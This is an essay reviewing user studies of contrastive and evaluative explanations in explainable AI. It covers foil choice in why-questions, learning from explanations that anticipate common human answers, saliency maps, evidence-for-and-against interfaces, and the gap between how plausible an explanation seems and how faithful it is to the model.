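The question "Why did Sally open the window?" has several possible foils. The asker may have expected Frank to open it, Sally to leave it shut, or Sally to turn on the air conditioning. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people 15 short scenarios, each with three foils like these. About a quarter of the participants chose the foil they thought the asker had in mind. The others did not see the why-question. One group judged what could happen next, another which alternative was closest to what had happened, and a third what could have happened instead.

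The foils people chose correlated most strongly with judgements about what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). Besch and Gerstenberg infer that listeners look for whatever the asker would have found more natural, given what they now know about the event.

In one version of the scenario, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and air conditioning would work better than opening the window. People might at first expect Sally to do nothing. Once they learn that she opened the window, they can infer that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour. They are then left wondering why she did not use the air conditioning.

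This account is plausible, but asking people what could have happened instead is close to asking them for a foil, so a strong correlation is not surprising. The askers were also fictional, so no choice of foil was right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows how listeners interpret a question but cannot measure how often they are right. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the asker knew as much about the scenario as they did, which is rarely true of someone questioning a model.

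They asked four language models the same questions, 50 times per scenario. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. The other two models, with 7 billion parameters each, matched in 6 and 5, about as many as guessing would match.

The models did worse when Besch and Gerstenberg compared the full spread of answers using cross-entropy, a measure on which lower is better. The models scored between 1.65 and 2.63, while one half of the human group predicted the other half with a score of 0.86. A model that divided its answers equally among the three foils would have scored 1.10, better than any of the four models. This suggests that the models often repeated one answer when many people chose another.

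Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened. This advice is sensible, but the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Newer models may also do better.

### Explanations that anticipate the user's answer

A system that knows what most people would answer can avoid guessing what one person has in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a simple model on ordinary people's choices and used its prediction of the likely human answer as the foil when explaining the AI's suggestion.

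Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62, exercises little, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. The one-sided explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her liking for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

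Buçinca and colleagues analysed results from 628 people in five groups. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was a simulation that gave the best answer about 71% of the time. The table shows averages adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
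|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% | 58% |

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. The gain was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. The researchers measured it immediately afterwards, so it may not last.

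The contrast did not improve people's decisions while they had the AI's help. They were correct 56% of the time with the predicted foil and 58% with the one-sided explanation, not a significant difference. The contrast also did not make them more likely to reject bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues point out that when the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse choice, so people were comparing two poor options. A foil that was the right answer might have helped.

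It is also unclear which part of the contrastive explanation produced the learning. The explanation met two demands at once by naming a rival and identifying where the rival was better. It also drew on an expert's judgement of which differences mattered, while the language model that wrote the one-sided explanations received only the suggested exercise and general information about the task. The group with random foils received the same kind of extra information and learned little more than the one-sided group. This suggests that the choice of foil mattered, but the difference between random and predicted foils was not significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs.

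Using a person's own answer as the foil did not produce significantly more learning than a one-sided explanation. People in this group also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the predicted foil, perhaps because being corrected after every answer is unpleasant.

The benefit varied among people who saw the predicted foil. Those who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for the rest.

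### Confidence is not understanding

Researchers who develop explanation methods often ask people how convincing the explanations are. In *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this for pairs of heatmaps that explain why an image classifier answered, say, "hummingbird" rather than "nightingale" (the foil). Their method slightly changes the picture to move the classifier towards the foil, then compares the network's internal activity on the original and changed pictures. The two maps show what favoured the answer and what favoured the foil.

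In one experiment, 100 engineering students rated explanation maps for ten pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. The contrastive maps averaged 4.34, ordinary Grad-CAM maps 4.02 and maps from a third method, I-GOS, 2.93. At the end, 92% of the students said the contrastive explanation had increased their confidence in the model.

These ratings measure how far the maps persuaded students to accept the model's answer. A map that made a wrong answer look reasonable could also receive a high rating. Before seeing any maps, the students guessed which labels the model might choose, so their guesses cannot show whether they learned anything from the maps.

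Other experiments give reasons to doubt people's own judgments of how much explanations help them. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) cites research in which people believed they understood a system after reading explanations that contained no useful information. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. The students in Yin and Neubig's test found contrastive explanations much more useful than their small gain in accuracy would justify.

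The heatmap experiment did not test counterfactual explanations either, despite the method's name, because the students saw the maps but did not have to say what change to a picture would alter its label. To test a counterfactual about a loan, a researcher could tell one group that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, and tell another group only that income had counted against the applicant. Both groups would then predict the model's decisions on new applicants. The first group should do better on applicants who closely resemble the original one. It might do worse on others if people wrongly took £45,000 to be a threshold for everyone.

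A counterfactual is also harder to distinguish from a contrast when there are only two possible results, as Buçinca and colleagues observe. In a loan decision, the only alternative to a refusal is a loan. An experiment on loans may therefore provide little evidence about whether people need a foil when a model has many options.

### Evidence for and against every option

Miller, whose earlier work did much to popularise contrastive explanation in AI, now sees a problem with using it to support decisions. An explanation of why a system's recommendation is better than a rival gives reasons for the recommendation, but little help to a user who suspects that the rival is right or who wants to compare two options that the system did not recommend.

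In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the user picks an option and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The user can repeat this for other options before deciding, and the system need not recommend anything. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories, and the system narrows these to three. For one of them, basal cell carcinoma, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against.

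He supports the proposal with research on how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it.

Some evidence suggests that recommendations make people fix on one answer. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots chose an airport in a simulated scenario. Six of the eight who saw an AI recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic there, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. This is a large difference, although the groups were very small.

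Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, carried out the first controlled comparison of evaluative AI with more usual designs. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price, using six features such as age and location. For each feature, a simple model supplied a score called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature, if the label is right) / P(feature, if some other label is right)]

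A positive score supports the label and a negative one counts against it. The score already compares the label with all its rivals combined, as the log odds of "cat" do in the picture example. The groups differed in what they saw:

| | Recommendation, with evidence for and against it | The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | Evidence for and against all three labels, no recommendation |
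|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Gave a different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The error score, known as the Brier score, penalises people more for mistakes they were confident about.

People followed the model into error much less often when they saw evidence for every label, which is the result Le and colleagues emphasise. This improvement seems to come from hiding the recommendation, since the middle column shows nearly the same improvement. Adding the evidence about rival labels reduced how often people ignored the model when it was right, from 41% of those cases to 24%, probably because people could now tell which label the evidence was about. The error score improved too. These results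 are the clearest experimental evidence here that people benefit from seeing the evidence about rivals.

Whether hiding the recommendation and showing all the evidence is better overall depends on how accurate the model is. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, this design would prevent about 21 errors for every 100 wrong answers from the model but add about 7 for every 100 right ones. Showing the recommendation would then lead to fewer errors once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

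Showing people evidence for and against each answer also does not protect them from a model's mistakes. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" was positive, and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared evaluative AI with other designs and found no significant difference in accuracy between any of them. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who only received a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. Miller had predicted that evaluative AI would take longer, and suggests using it for important, infrequent decisions.

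The designs did change how much evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold separately from people's ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people had tools for exploring alternative interpretations and also saw a recommendation, the threshold was still 0.21 lower. Without the recommendation, the change was 0.09 and not significant.

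Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because it changes which mistakes people make without changing how many. It would be worrying in a criminal investigation, where a lower threshold means more false accusations. But people without AI were very cautious in this task and tended to miss themes that were there. Whether a lower threshold does harm depends on which kind of mistake is worse.

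Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking result that supports showing both sides. When a language model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, people were less likely to accept its wrong verdicts. But a claim has only two possible verdicts, so one extra explanation covers the only alternative. A system with thousands of possible outputs has to shortlist some of them before explaining any. A user of Miller's skin lesion system would never examine the evidence for a diagnosis that the system had wrongly left off the shortlist.

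### What user studies cannot show about faithfulness

People can learn from an explanation that does not describe how the system reached its answer, as happened in the exercise experiment. When Buçinca and colleagues wanted the simulated AI to make a mistake, they took its suggestion from the model of ordinary people's choices. The reasons in the contrastive explanations still came from the expert's priorities, which played no part in choosing that suggestion. The explanations could nevertheless teach people true facts about Pilates.

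People may also prefer an explanation because it leaves out evidence of a flaw in the model. In the biographies that Eberle and colleagues used, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. Annotators did not choose gendered words as reasons, but such words were sometimes among the five most important in the models' attributions, particularly for GPT-2. If a model did rely on "she" to identify a nurse, an explanation that omitted the word would look more sensible to most readers but be less faithful. Eberle and colleagues therefore separate how plausible an explanation is to people from how faithful it is to the model.

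Asking people to predict a model's answers is a better test of an explanation than asking for their opinions, because their predictions can be checked against the model's behaviour. But an explanation can improve predictions just by giving people useful information about the task. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, explanations written by an unrelated model helped predictors almost as much as the model's own. A faithful account of a large network may also fail to improve predictions, because such an account may be too complicated for anyone to use.

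An experiment could separate these effects by using a model whose workings the researchers know, such as a small classifier with fixed weights. One group would see an explanation citing the evidence that led the classifier to choose its answer over the rival. Another would see an equally fluent contrast citing evidence the classifier had ignored. If both groups gave the same ratings and learned the same amount about the task, but only the first became better at predicting the classifier's outputs, this would show that prediction depended on the explanation's faithfulness and the other two measures did not.
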